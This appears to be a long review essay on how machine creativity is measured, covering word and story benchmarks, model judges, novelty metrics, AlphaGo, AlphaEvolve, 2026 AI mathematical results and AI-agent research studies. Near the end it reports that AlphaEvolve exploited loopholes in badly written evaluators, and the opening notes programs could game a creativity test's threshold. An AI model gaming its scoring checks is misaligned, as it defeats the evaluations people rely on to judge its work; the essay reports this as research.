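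The new test is closer to the standard definition of creativity because it requires answers to be both unusual and fitting. It still has the weakness that the greedy program exposed, since a program that knew the relevance threshold could also search for words that pass it. Any fixed formula has this weakness once models or the people who train them can optimize for it. The tests are therefore most useful as quick checks, by researchers who do not train models to score well on them.

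## Benchmarks for stories and ideas, 2024 to 2026

People who want a creative machine usually want stories, designs or research ideas from it, so some researchers score these products directly instead of asking for a list of ten unrelated nouns. Scoring products fits the standard definition of creativity better than a word test does, but someone has to judge how good each product is, and the results depend heavily on who judges.

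### What the laboratories report

Companies that build language models mostly measure abilities other than creativity. They usually publish a system card, a long document about tests and risks, with each new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, has a capabilities chapter with 18 headings for tests, covering programming, mathematics, long documents, web search, teams of agents, images, office work, healthcare, languages and biology. None is for creative writing or generating ideas. Some of the tests, such as the one on protein design, may well require creativity, but Anthropic lists that one under life sciences.

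In an earlier card, from June 2026, Anthropic reported that its new model preferred more creative and narrative tasks than Opus 4.8 did. A model can prefer writing stories without being good at it. Creative work is probably missing from the tests for the same reason as before 2016, which is that it has no answer key.

The best-known general measure of creative writing is the ranking that the voting website Arena publishes for creative writing requests. In *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared it with Arena's other rankings and found correlations of 0.94 with the overall ranking, 0.89 with instruction following, 0.67 with mathematics and 0.63 with programming. The creative writing ranking therefore adds very little information to the overall ranking. Either the best models are also the best writers, or voters reward the same general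 qualities whatever the request.

### Expert and lay readers

In 2024 Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues published an influential test in which experts assessed short stories in detail. Some were published stories, and the others were written by language models from the plots of those stories. The models fell well short of experienced writers. The test is hard to repeat on a large scale because it needs experts for every story and language models were poor at imitating their judgments.

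Chakrabarty later worked on *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which tested single expressions. In it, 26 professional writers read 100 passages of about 400 words. Half came from fiction in *The New Yorker*, and two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, wrote the other half from summaries of the same texts. The writers marked whether each highlighted expression made sense by itself, fitted its context and was original. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three criteria. These criteria follow the standard definition of creativity, with quality split into sense and fit.

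The odds that an expression counted as creative were 0.50 times as high for OLMo as for human authors, and 0.59 times as high for OLMo-2. If one human expression in ten is creative, half the odds means about one in nineteen for the model. Saakyan and colleagues found almost the same ratios, 0.51 and 0.52, for two much stronger models, GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. Each of these two models wrote only five passages, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. Their makers have since released several newer models, and *The New Yorker* is a very high standard of comparison.

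Ordinary people are a fairer standard for some purposes. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) compared 60 people with 60 models, from GPT-3.5 to models of late 2024. Each wrote stories of up to five sentences around sets of three words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". The instructions ruled out the obvious story about posting a letter. After the researchers removed unusable stories, 431 remained.

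Three groups rated the stories from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them, and guessed whether each was by a person or a machine. The experts were two psychology graduate students with experience in creative writing. The lay readers were 96 British residents, who rated 273 of the stories.

| Judges | Creativity of people's stories | Creativity of models' stories | Correct guesses about the author |
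|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 94% |
| 96 lay readers | 2.45 | 3.65 | 81% |
| Three language models | 2.41 | 4.26 | 71% |

The experts and the lay readers disagreed about whether the people or the models were more creative, with each set of readers favoring a different group by more than a point. Ismayilzada and colleagues measured features of the stories to find out why. The experts gave higher scores to stories that differed more in meaning from other stories about the same three words. Lay readers and model judges gave such stories lower scores and preferred stories with many different words. The models wrote longer, more repetitive stories with more complicated sentences. The phrase "in the heart of the" occurred 33 times in their stories, while no five-word phrase occurred more than twice in the people's.

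Expertise may not fully explain the difference between expert and lay ratings. Each expert rated all 431 stories, while a lay reader rated about 14 (273 stories with five ratings each, shared among 96 readers). Someone who has read dozens of machine stories set in the heart of a bustling city will find the next one unoriginal, but a reader who has seen three or four may find it charming. The experts also recognized the machine's work almost every time, so any dislike of machine writing could have lowered the scores they gave. An experiment in which lay readers also read hundreds of stories would show how much of the difference comes from training.

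The lay readers' scores still matter to a company that sells a writing assistant, since most customers read one story at a time. But the scores are a poor guide to novelty, because nobody can tell how uncommon a story is without knowing the other stories.

### Scientists rate ideas about their own papers

Research ideas need judges with much narrower expertise. For *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) turned to the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. A language model extracted the puzzle each paper addressed, its background and its hypotheses. The researchers then gave 26 other models only the puzzle and background and asked them for hypotheses.

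Each author received five of the resulting ideas, chosen to be as different as possible, and rated them from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. A total of 6,749 scientists took part. After the researchers discarded careless answers, 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists remained.

The 19 models that answer directly produced hypotheses that clustered closely. The seven reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, produced more varied ones, and the researchers found no significant difference in variety between these and the hypotheses written by people. The evidence that models produce similar work came mostly from metaphors, mottos and other short writing, and this result limits how far it applies.

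The models also hardly ever proposed a substantive null hypothesis, the idea that an expected effect is absent. Human authors did so in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so far less often. In 90.6% of the cases where an author had proposed one, no model did. Models with web search did little better. Bao and colleagues suspect that the models learned to avoid null hypotheses because scientists often leave negative results unpublished. The gap concerns a rare kind of idea, but it matters because proposing that an accepted effect does not exist is one way to break with a field's assumptions.

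Scientists' willingness to pursue an idea was a poor measure of its creativity. It rose much more with the idea's probability of being true (coefficient 0.31) than with its novelty (0.12). Scientists were also more willing to pursue ideas that resembled their own, although they rated those ideas as less novel. Frequently cited scientists were less willing to pursue ideas in general, even though they did not rate them lower.

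The study does not show whether the models' ideas were better or worse than people's, because the scientists rated no human ideas. They also knew that a machine had written the ideas they were reading, which could have raised or lowered all the ratings.

### Language models as judges

Experts are slow and expensive, so most large benchmarks use models as judges. Bao and colleagues could check model judges against 25,139 sets of expert ratings. They gave three models from 2025 the same instructions and scale as the scientists. No model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any question.

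One reason was that the model judges were lenient, putting nearly every idea in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists gave weak ideas very low scores. Telling the judges to use extreme scores hardly helped. Asking them to choose the better of two ideas removes the need for a scale, but then they agreed with the scientist only 53% to 61% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Their choices also changed when the researchers reworded the question in a logically equivalent way.

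The judges also gave higher novelty scores to ideas that models had written. DeepSeek R1 gave the models' hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' own 6.20, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. Experts did not rate the human ideas, so the models' ideas may really have been more novel. But the story judges had a similar preference, and experts disagreed with them.

A high score for a judge's own model family can come from favoritism or from general leniency. *IdeaScientist* (2026) separates the two with a calculation:

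excess self-preference = (judge's score for its own family − other judges' average for the same work) − (judge's average difference from the others on all work)

Suppose a judge gives work from its own family an 8 and the other judges give that work a 7. If the judge usually scores 0.6 points higher than the others, its excess self-preference is only 0.4 points.

Low agreement is sometimes unavoidable because experts disagree with one another. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), people chose the better of competing research proposals, and their agreement was 0.238, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model judge still matched the human majority on 34 of the 39 comparisons with a clear result. Judges have also improved. For *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas on six qualities, including novelty. The experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with one another.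 The average correlation with the experts' scores was 0.59 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.43 for a smaller judge, Qwen3.8-27B.

That result weakens the case against model judges, but GPT-6 Astra had also generated all 72 ideas, so the experiment could not show whether it prefers machine-written ideas to human ones. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) has better evidence. Its model judges scored the ideas of landmark human papers, rewritten in the benchmark's format, 1.00 to 2.24 points above the models' average in all five disciplines. Model judges can therefore prefer human ideas, at least famous ones that they may recognize from their training data. Different judges in the same benchmark ranked the models almost identically, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.99, but they differed most from people on close decisions about originality, so their agreement may partly reflect mistakes they share because of similar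 training.

*Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) compares two automatic scores, one for originality and one for the novelty of a method, on 2,708 ideas. The correlation between them was only 0.35 for single ideas but 0.79 for the averages of 14 combinations of model and method. Averaging removes much of the random error, so a benchmark can rank systems fairly well even if its judges are unreliable about any one idea. Averaging does not remove a preference that all the judges share, however, and a scientist choosing which of 50 ideas to pursue needs reliable scores for single ideas.

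Training a judge on experts' ratings helps. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small open model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' preferences. On pairs of ideas it had not seen, it picked the one the scientist had rated more novel 69% of the time in biology and 64% in the social sciences. They compare this with peer reviewers for 46 conferences, who agreed on the better of two papers 61% of the time. The comparison is loose, because the reviewers judged whole papers by different authors, while each pair of ideas came from a single scientist's ratings. A judge trained this way also learns scientists' current preferences, including their caution.

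### Novelty times quality

Wang and colleagues reviewed 82 papers on the creativity of language models in October 2026 and found that the tests differed in almost every respect. They proposed that the tests nevertheless all measure how well a model does on uncommon tasks, which statisticians would call the long tail of a distribution.

The proposal begins with a formula from earlier work by Vishakh Padmakumar, a member of the team, and others:

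creativity = novelty × quality

Both values run from 0 to 1. Because they are multiplied, a high value on one cannot make up for a complete lack of the other, so a page of random letters and a correct long division both score close to 0.

To measure novelty, Wang and colleagues used the Pile, a large 2020 collection of text for training language models. A text's novelty is the share of its four-word sequences that do not occur in the collection. "The cat sat on the mat" contains three such sequences: "the cat sat on", "cat sat on the" and "sat on the mat". If only one were missing from the Pile, the sentence's novelty would be 1/3.

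Each prompt then gets a single novelty score, which is the square root of the product of the prompt's own novelty and the average novelty of all the models' answers to it. A prompt with a novelty of 0.50 whose answers average 0.72 scores √(0.50 × 0.72) = 0.60. A model's creativity on a benchmark is the average, over all the prompts, of the prompt's novelty score times the quality of the model's answer.

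Suppose half of a benchmark's prompts are common, with a novelty of 0.2, and half are unusual, with a novelty of 0.8.

| | Quality on common prompts (novelty 0.2) | Quality on unusual prompts (novelty 0.8) | Average quality | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5)/2 = 0.29 |
| Model B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.7)/2 = 0.35 |

An ordinary benchmark would show a tie, but by this measure model B is more creative because it does better on the unusual prompts, where a difference in quality counts four times as much as on the common ones.

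However, the score gives a model almost no credit for its own originality. All models share the prompt's novelty score, so if one model answered an unusual prompt with a cliché and another with something nobody had written before, both would receive the same score if a judge thought the answers equally good. The measure therefore rewards competence in unfamiliar situations, which is valuable but only part of what people mean by creativity.

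Wang and colleagues applied the idea to 15 benchmarks (ten for writing, two for mathematics and three for answering questions) and 26 open models. Benchmarks designed to test creativity lay further out in the tail than standard ones on similar tasks. Some designers made their benchmarks unusual by choosing rare problems, such as competition mathematics that needs an unorthodox approach. Others asked for creative answers. Others added constraints, such as requiring a story to take place in a coastal town and include flashbacks, much as an evaluator would in Riedl's Lovelace 2.0 test.

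A prompt can be unusual without being hard. In a collection of competition mathematics problems, 7% of the problems chosen for novelty were also chosen for difficulty, compared with 17% of problems chosen at random.

The researchers then tested whether unusual prompts measure creativity better, using Arena's creative writing ranking as the human standard. They split the prompts of one writing benchmark into five equal groups by novelty and ranked the models on each group. These rankings put 53% to 58% of model pairs in the same order as Arena on the three least unusual groups, and 67% to 70% on the two most unusual groups.

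Other results weaken this support. On six further benchmarks, agreement was higher in the most unusual group than in the least unusual one on three, lower on two and equal on one. A similar rise also appeared on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, which does not test creative writing. Arena's writing ranking is nearly the same as its overall ranking, so unusual prompts may be better at showing which models are generally strong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate creativity from general ability.

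### Methods that are supposed to make models more creative

Wang and colleagues tested ten techniques for increasing creativity on four small open models with 237 prompts, and measured the quality of answers to the most unusual quarter of the prompts. The table shows six of the techniques.

| Method | Novelty | Quality on the most unusual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Min-*p* sampling | 0.37 | 0.56 |
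| Brainstorming, then narrowing down | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Raising the temperature by half | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Giving the model a persona | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Doubling the temperature | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Training on preferences for creative answers | 0.56 | 0.10 |

Eight of the ten methods raised novelty, but all eight lowered quality on the unusual prompts. Only min-*p* sampling improved quality on those prompts, and it made the text less novel.

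How bad the trade looks depends on the measure. Multiplying each method's average novelty by its average quality over all prompts approximates the original formula. The untreated models score about 0.23 this way, and doubling the temperature lowers the score to 0.14. Brainstorming scores 0.25, a small improvement by this measure, even though quality on the unusual prompts fell.

Part of the drop in quality may also be measurement error. Wang and colleagues measured writing quality with a reward model. When Bao and colleagues tested another version of that reward model on scientists' ideas, it picked the more novel idea 49% of the time, no better than chance. A reward model that favors familiar text would give an unusual answer a low score even if the answer were good. The models were also small, with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, scored 0.61 on the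 unusual prompts without any special method, so stronger models may lose less quality on unusual answers.

### What word sequences miss

A four-word sequence can be new because the idea is new or because someone reworded an old one. "Moving clocks run slow" states a consequence of Einstein's theory of 1905, while "Chronology resembles a brook" is a clumsy rewording of the old comparison of time to a river. If neither occurred in the reference text, both would have a novelty of 1. Because the Pile, the reference collection, dates from 2020, any four-word sequence that includes "ChatGPT" also counts as novel, however ordinary the sentence.

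Saakyan and colleagues compared this kind of novelty with writers' judgments of creativity. They calculated how improbable each expression was given the OLMo models' training text. Writers were more likely to judge unusual expressions creative, but in about 91% of ratings of the most unusual quarter of expressions, they did not. About a quarter of the creative expressions were less unusual than average. A writer praised one of these, "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", for its effect in the story, though its words are common.

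Saakyan and colleagues found that the OLMo models' expressions were less likely to fit the context when they used rarer word sequences, but they found no such effect in the human passages. For example, GPT-5 wrote of blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", a phrase that was presumably new but that the reader rejected. Professional writers apparently know when an unusual phrase will work, and the Dartmouth proposal attributed this kind of guidance to intuition.

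Model judges may be a better way to measure novelty in writing. Saakyan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to mark the original expressions in each passage and scored its choices against the writers' on a scale from 0 to 100. It scored 41, compared with about 10 for random choices. It was much worse at finding expressions that did not fit, scoring about 14, compared with 2 for random choices. On a separate set of passages, GPT-5's count of original expressions predicted expert writers' preferences slightly better than an index based on word sequences did. Its count of expressions that did not fit did not predict those preferences. The judge can therefore help measure the novelty part of creativity, but it often misses the mistakes that make a novel phrase bad.

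### Solving the task and exploring alternatives

In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026) tested convergent and divergent performance separately. The models had to solve practical problems with everyday objects, propose research ideas and write the middle of a story.

For divergent performance, a model suggested ten possible next steps at each stage of its solution. A program put the steps with the same meaning into groups and calculated the semantic entropy:

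H = −sum_i p_i log p_i

Here p_i is the probability of group *i*. If one group has most of the probability, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.33. If five groups are equally likely, it is about 1.61. On 50 practical problems, this measure agreed more closely than four simpler measures with people's judgments about which model had the broader range of ideas. For convergent performance, a team of models judged whether the finished solution was feasible, safe and effective. On 50 solutions, their verdicts matched the human majority 85% of the time, about as often as a single person's did.

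The table shows some of the results for the practical problems.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Success at the task (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, 7 billion values | 2.19 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion values | 2.13 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion values | 2.08 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.02 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 2.08 | 0.63 |

Success rose strongly with model size and release date, but the range of ideas did not. Tan and colleagues conclude that current training mainly improves correctness and structured reasoning. That fits the evidence that post-training narrows a model's output and that general ability is only weakly linked to the number of different answers a model gives.

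However, the measure had very little room to increase. Ten suggestions can form at most ten groups, so the highest possible entropy is log 10, or about 2.30 with natural logarithms, the usual choice. The small Vicuna model had already reached 95% of that. Not all the other tasks follow the same pattern. In story writing, GPT-4o had an entropy of 2.17 and the smaller Llama model 1.89, so the stronger model explored more. The models date from 2023 to 2025.

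Tan and colleagues found that reasoning made no consistent difference to entropy, while Bao and colleagues found more variety among reasoning models. Tan and colleagues counted the directions that a single model considers when asked repeatedly, whereas Bao and colleagues compared the finished ideas of several models. A group of reasoning models could cover many ideas even if each model always returned to the same one.

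*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tested models on finding new uses for household objects and found a limit even in their ability to solve the task. Performance soon stopped improving with model size, and strong general reasoning did not reliably help. Models often picked an object that could work but could not identify which part would do the job or explain why.

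## Solved open problems as evidence of creativity, 2016 to 2026

Readers disagree about which stories are creative, but a game of Go has a winner, and anyone can check a formal proof. Achievement can therefore serve as a measure of creativity. A machine that produces something new that experts value has met the standard definition of creativity without taking a test. Machines have done this many times since 2016, mostly in games and mathematics. People still disagree about how much credit the machines deserve and whether the definition is too weak.

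### AlphaGo's move 37

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles at Go, by four games to one. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects firsthand accounts of surprising results, including one by David Silver, who was in Seoul with DeepMind's team for the match. Go players learn from a young age to play a shoulder hit, a move diagonally above an opponent's stone, only on the third or fourth line from the edge. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played one on the fifth line. Some players thought the person placing its stones had made a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win.

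AlphaGo combined a search through possible continuations with two neural networks, a policy network that suggested moves and a value network that predicted the winner. The policy network first learned from thousands of expert games what people tend to play. AlphaGo then played thousands of games against versions of itself and learned from its mistakes.

This design gave AlphaGo a number for each half of the standard definition of creativity, with the chance that a person would play a move measuring its novelty and the predicted result measuring its quality. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose move 37, according to the professional player Fan Hui, quoted by Google Arts & Culture.

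The 1 in 10,000 figure for move 37 is less remarkable than it sounds. If neither player had captured a stone, the board had 361 − 36 = 325 empty points before that move. If 300 of them each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, a person would still play one of them 3% of the time. Unusual moves are easy to find, but nearly all of them are bad. Move 37 stood out because it was unusual and also worked. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* gives the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which helped him to his only win, so by this measure he was as inventive as the program.

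AlphaGo had begun with human games, and its policy network had learned the habits that made move 37 look unlikely, although Fan Hui credited the move to a program free of human tradition and teaching. AlphaGo could override those habits because it also had evidence about who wins. Rochester had hoped that chance would overcome a programmer's prejudices in this way, and chance did play a part. The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues that AlphaGo must have learned the value of such moves by playing itself, and that with different luck it might never have tried them.

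A later version, AlphaGo Zero, provides better evidence of creativity than a single move. During 40 days of playing against itself, it discovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years. It then dropped some of them for sequences that people did not know, and Silver reports that top players now study and use these. Experts had thus accepted a machine's ideas, which Csikszentmihalyi required for creativity. In Boden's terms, the new sequences are exploratory creativity because the rules of Go stayed the same, but they could be called transformational if the conventions of good play count as rules.

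Lee said he had thought AlphaGo was a machine that calculates probabilities until he saw move 37. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he concluded. Other experts were divided. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) describes a newspaper article in which Pedro Domingos called the move creative, while another expert, Kaplan, credited it to clever programming.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Go has a fixed set of legal moves, while a mathematician can write down anything. FunSearch, a system that Google DeepMind announced in December 2023, narrows the choice by searching through computer programs. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, combined a language model with an evaluator, a piece of code that scores answers, because such models often produce statements that are plausible but wrong. FunSearch found better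 solutions to the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose from a grid with three positions in each direction without any three lying on a line. AlphaEvolve, its successor from 2025, works in a similar way:

1. A person writes a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the best programs so far and shows them to a language model.
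3. The language model writes changed versions.
4. The evaluator runs each version and scores the result.
5. AlphaEvolve keeps the versions with higher scores and returns to step 2.

The kissing number problem shows why the evaluator matters. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions it is six, which anyone can check with coins. In 11 dimensions it is unknown, but AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, a record at the time. To check that none of them overlap, a computer only has to calculate the distances between 175,528 pairs of spheres.

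Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports a trial of its system on more than 50 open problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution on about 75% of them and improved on it for 20%. One improvement was a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 64 for the schoolbook method and 49 for a method from 1969. AlphaEvolve rewrites whole files of up to hundreds of lines, while FunSearch changed a single function of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve also needs thousands of suggestions from its language models, where FunSearch used millions.

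In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported its failures as well as its successes. AlphaEvolve mostly evolved programs that search for answers, rather than programs that write one down directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. One slow, compute-heavy call to a language model could then start a fast search through millions of candidates. Programs that searched broadly tended to do well early on, while programs that made fine adjustments did better later.

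Small changes usually ruined the heuristics in Lenat's EURISKO, but a language model has seen so much code that its changes usually make sense.

### How far this matches Rochester's idea

AlphaEvolve is close to the guided randomness that Rochester described. It gets its variation from language models that choose words partly at random, and its guidance from what those models have learned, the evaluator and the advice in the prompt. Rochester could not say where a machine would get its hunches, but AlphaEvolve's come largely from human writing and code.

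Georgiev and colleagues also found that runs using only expensive language models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used cheap ones too. The cheap models' ideas were generally worse but more varied, and the researchers suggest that some randomness or "naive creativity" may be useful. They compared a strong model with one that cost about a fifteenth as much per input token and a thirtieth as much per output token. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls on one fairly easy problem, so a solution cost roughly a seventh to a fifteenth as much. On a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate solutions.

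The evaluator recognizes good guesses, a step that Rochester's scheme left out. It works best when it also rewards partial success. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that each touches all the others. Georgiev and colleagues could have counted the touching pairs, but the search went faster when the score was based on the distances between cylinders and improved as they came closer. Like the clicks in Simon's defective safe, such a score signals partial progress.

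The match is weakest for long-unsolved problems, where Rochester expected bizarre deviations. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve excels at results that were within reach but that nobody had spent the time to find. They did not think it was the right tool where progress needs a deep new insight. A four-dimensional construction it produced largely matched one in the literature that they had not given it, differing only in part of the space.

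### The mathematics of 2026

Within months, AI systems had solved problems that did need such insight. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* The problem asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős thought that for large *n* the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than *n*.

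By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first one.

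The mathematician Terence Tao, one of Georgiev's coauthors, wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force was highly unlikely to find it. A rough count shows why. Three polynomials of degree 5 or less in three variables have 56 coefficients each, or 168 in all. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be 3¹⁶⁸ maps to try, a number with 81 digits. The model, the people using it or both must have guided the search.

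*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists ten later results from OpenAI's internal Astra model, including a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture. It also lists solutions to many more of Erdős's problems by the company's GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Pro models.

These results are historically new and correct, but a machine-made proof can still be less useful to mathematicians than proofs usually are. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science, describes a project called GRH Polymath, named for the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on prime numbers. Its members are trying to extract a readable proof from a machine-checked one that nobody yet understands. Mathematicians value a proof partly for showing why something is true, and so far this one shows only that the result is true. Correctness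 is the only part of a proof's quality that is easy to measure.

The 2026 records for elliptic curves raise a different doubt. An elliptic curve is a kind of equation in two unknowns, and its rank measures how rich its set of solutions in fractions is. Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) that AI-assisted searches had raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 since August. The curves were new, but the searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Under the standard definition, the new curves are creative products if they are valuable, though much of the inventiveness behind them was Elkies's.

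### A dispute over who was first

Outside mathematics, it can be hard to establish that a scientific result is new. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents, language models that act on their own, had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and discovered an enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Bacteria use CRISPR against viruses, and biologists use it to edit genes.

According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times in September that it did not train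 Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

If Mestre is right, the finding was not new to history, though it may have been new to the agents. Outsiders cannot easily tell, because that depends on what was in the training data, what the agents read during the search and what people told them. The finding's value was also uncertain, because as of early October nobody knew what the enzymes do. MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition (2026) reports a broader objection, that new knowledge comes from people working together with a growing set of tools, so it makes little sense to credit a single discoverer, human or machine.

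### Thirty-five laboratories of AI agents

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a twelve-week study published in November 2026 by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and 41 colleagues, gives a better idea of everyday research by AI than individual discoveries do. People at 35 laboratories supplied the computers, budgets and research topics for 936 AI agents but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly about small language models, and reviewed one another's work.

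*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes two comparisons of AI agents' research with human research. In the first, two of Google's Gemini models rated 202 agent studies and 202 matched human preprints on a 10-point scale, with authorship hidden. The table shows the agents' average rating minus the human average.

| Quality | Agents compared with people |
|---|---|
| Claims that match the evidence | +2.08 |
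| Experimental rigor | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to repeat the work | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

The gap in novelty is small, and the study's own tests give reason to distrust such ratings. None of the 21 setups in which language models judged papers from the text alone passed a simple check that used scrambled words.

The other comparison covered continual learning, the study of how a model can learn new things without losing old skills. Of 166 human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, a phenomenon or a way of testing, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. The difference is too large to dismiss, but the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which favor new methods, and the agent studies had gone through no such selection.

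The agents did not avoid negative results, unlike the models that Bao and colleagues asked for hypotheses. They reported support for the main hypothesis in only 22.6% of their studies. But they explored poorly as a group. In controlled trials, agents that saw one another's scores clustered around an early leader. Rochester had recommended that groups of scientists use randomness to prevent this kind of duplication.

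### Failures and human help

A list of solved problems cannot show how often a system fails, because people mostly announce successes. Suppose two systems have each solved ten open problems. If one tried 20 problems and the other 10,000, their success rates are 50% and 0.1%, but their lists of solved problems would look equally good.

Published success rates vary widely, partly because they count different things. FunSearch's cap set result took "a couple of million suggestions" and a few dozen repetitions of the whole process (Willison, 2023). *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports that three of four attempts to have language models carry out research from idea to publication failed. AlphaEvolve's 20% is a share of problems, each of which took many failed programs. As with Ritchie's ratios, a low success rate does not rule out creativity, but it shows how much the results depended on checking.

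The human contribution is just as hard to determine. Georgiev and colleagues needed only a few hours on average to set up a problem for AlphaEvolve, but the system always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. They thought the best results came from people and the system working together. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The system also exploited loopholes in badly written evaluators, which people had to notice and close.

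In one experiment by Georgiev and colleagues, a single hint greatly improved AlphaEvolve's results. The problem concerned Nikodym sets in a finite plane of *q*² points, where *q* is the square of a prime number. Every point of the plane must lie on a line whose other points all belong to the set, and the aim is to leave out as many points as possible. Without the hint, AlphaEvolve left out a number of points that grew like *q* log *q*. The researchers then told it that a number close to *q*^(3/2) was possible, and it soon found sets that left out about that many. For *q* = 101² = 10,201, the two expressions come to about 94,000 and 1,030,000, a difference of roughly a factor of ten, ignoring constants.

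Colton, Pease and Ritchie proposed comparing runs with and without a piece of knowledge. Researchers can do this easily with AlphaEvolve because they control the prompt. It is much harder for a famous result such as the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, because the answer is now public and any newer model may have learned it in training. A fair repetition requires the original model and a full record of what people told it.

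### Is solving the problem enough?

Those who judge creativity by its products consider the disproof of a conjecture that had stood for 80 years creative, whoever or whatever found it. Teresa Amabile, a psychologist who defends this view, wrote that judges "shouldn't need to know where a product came from". Google DeepMind had already written of "the creativity of large language models" when it announced AlphaEvolve. May (2026), in *Google thinks maths proves its AI is genuinely creative… but is it?*, doubted that mathematics could settle whether AI is creative.

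The usual objection to treating solved problems as evidence of creativity is that creativity requires intention. Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, examine the arguments for this requirement and reject it. Defenders of the requirement rely on cases like Gaut's accidental painting. They also argue that calling someone creative is praise, and that praise makes sense only for those responsible for what they do.

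Pearson and colleagues reply that people already describe evolution and AI as creative while denying that either has intentions. They show that the phrase "creative AI" has become much more common in books since about 2017, and more recently in the news. This is weak evidence, as they partly concede, because people also use the phrase when denying that AI is creative, and as a name for software that makes pictures or music. They argue more convincingly that artists often cannot say what they were aiming at, and that a program pursuing a goal is not like a person who trips over a paint pot. AlphaEvolve did not find its arrangement of 593 spheres by accident, since every step of the search aimed at a higher score.

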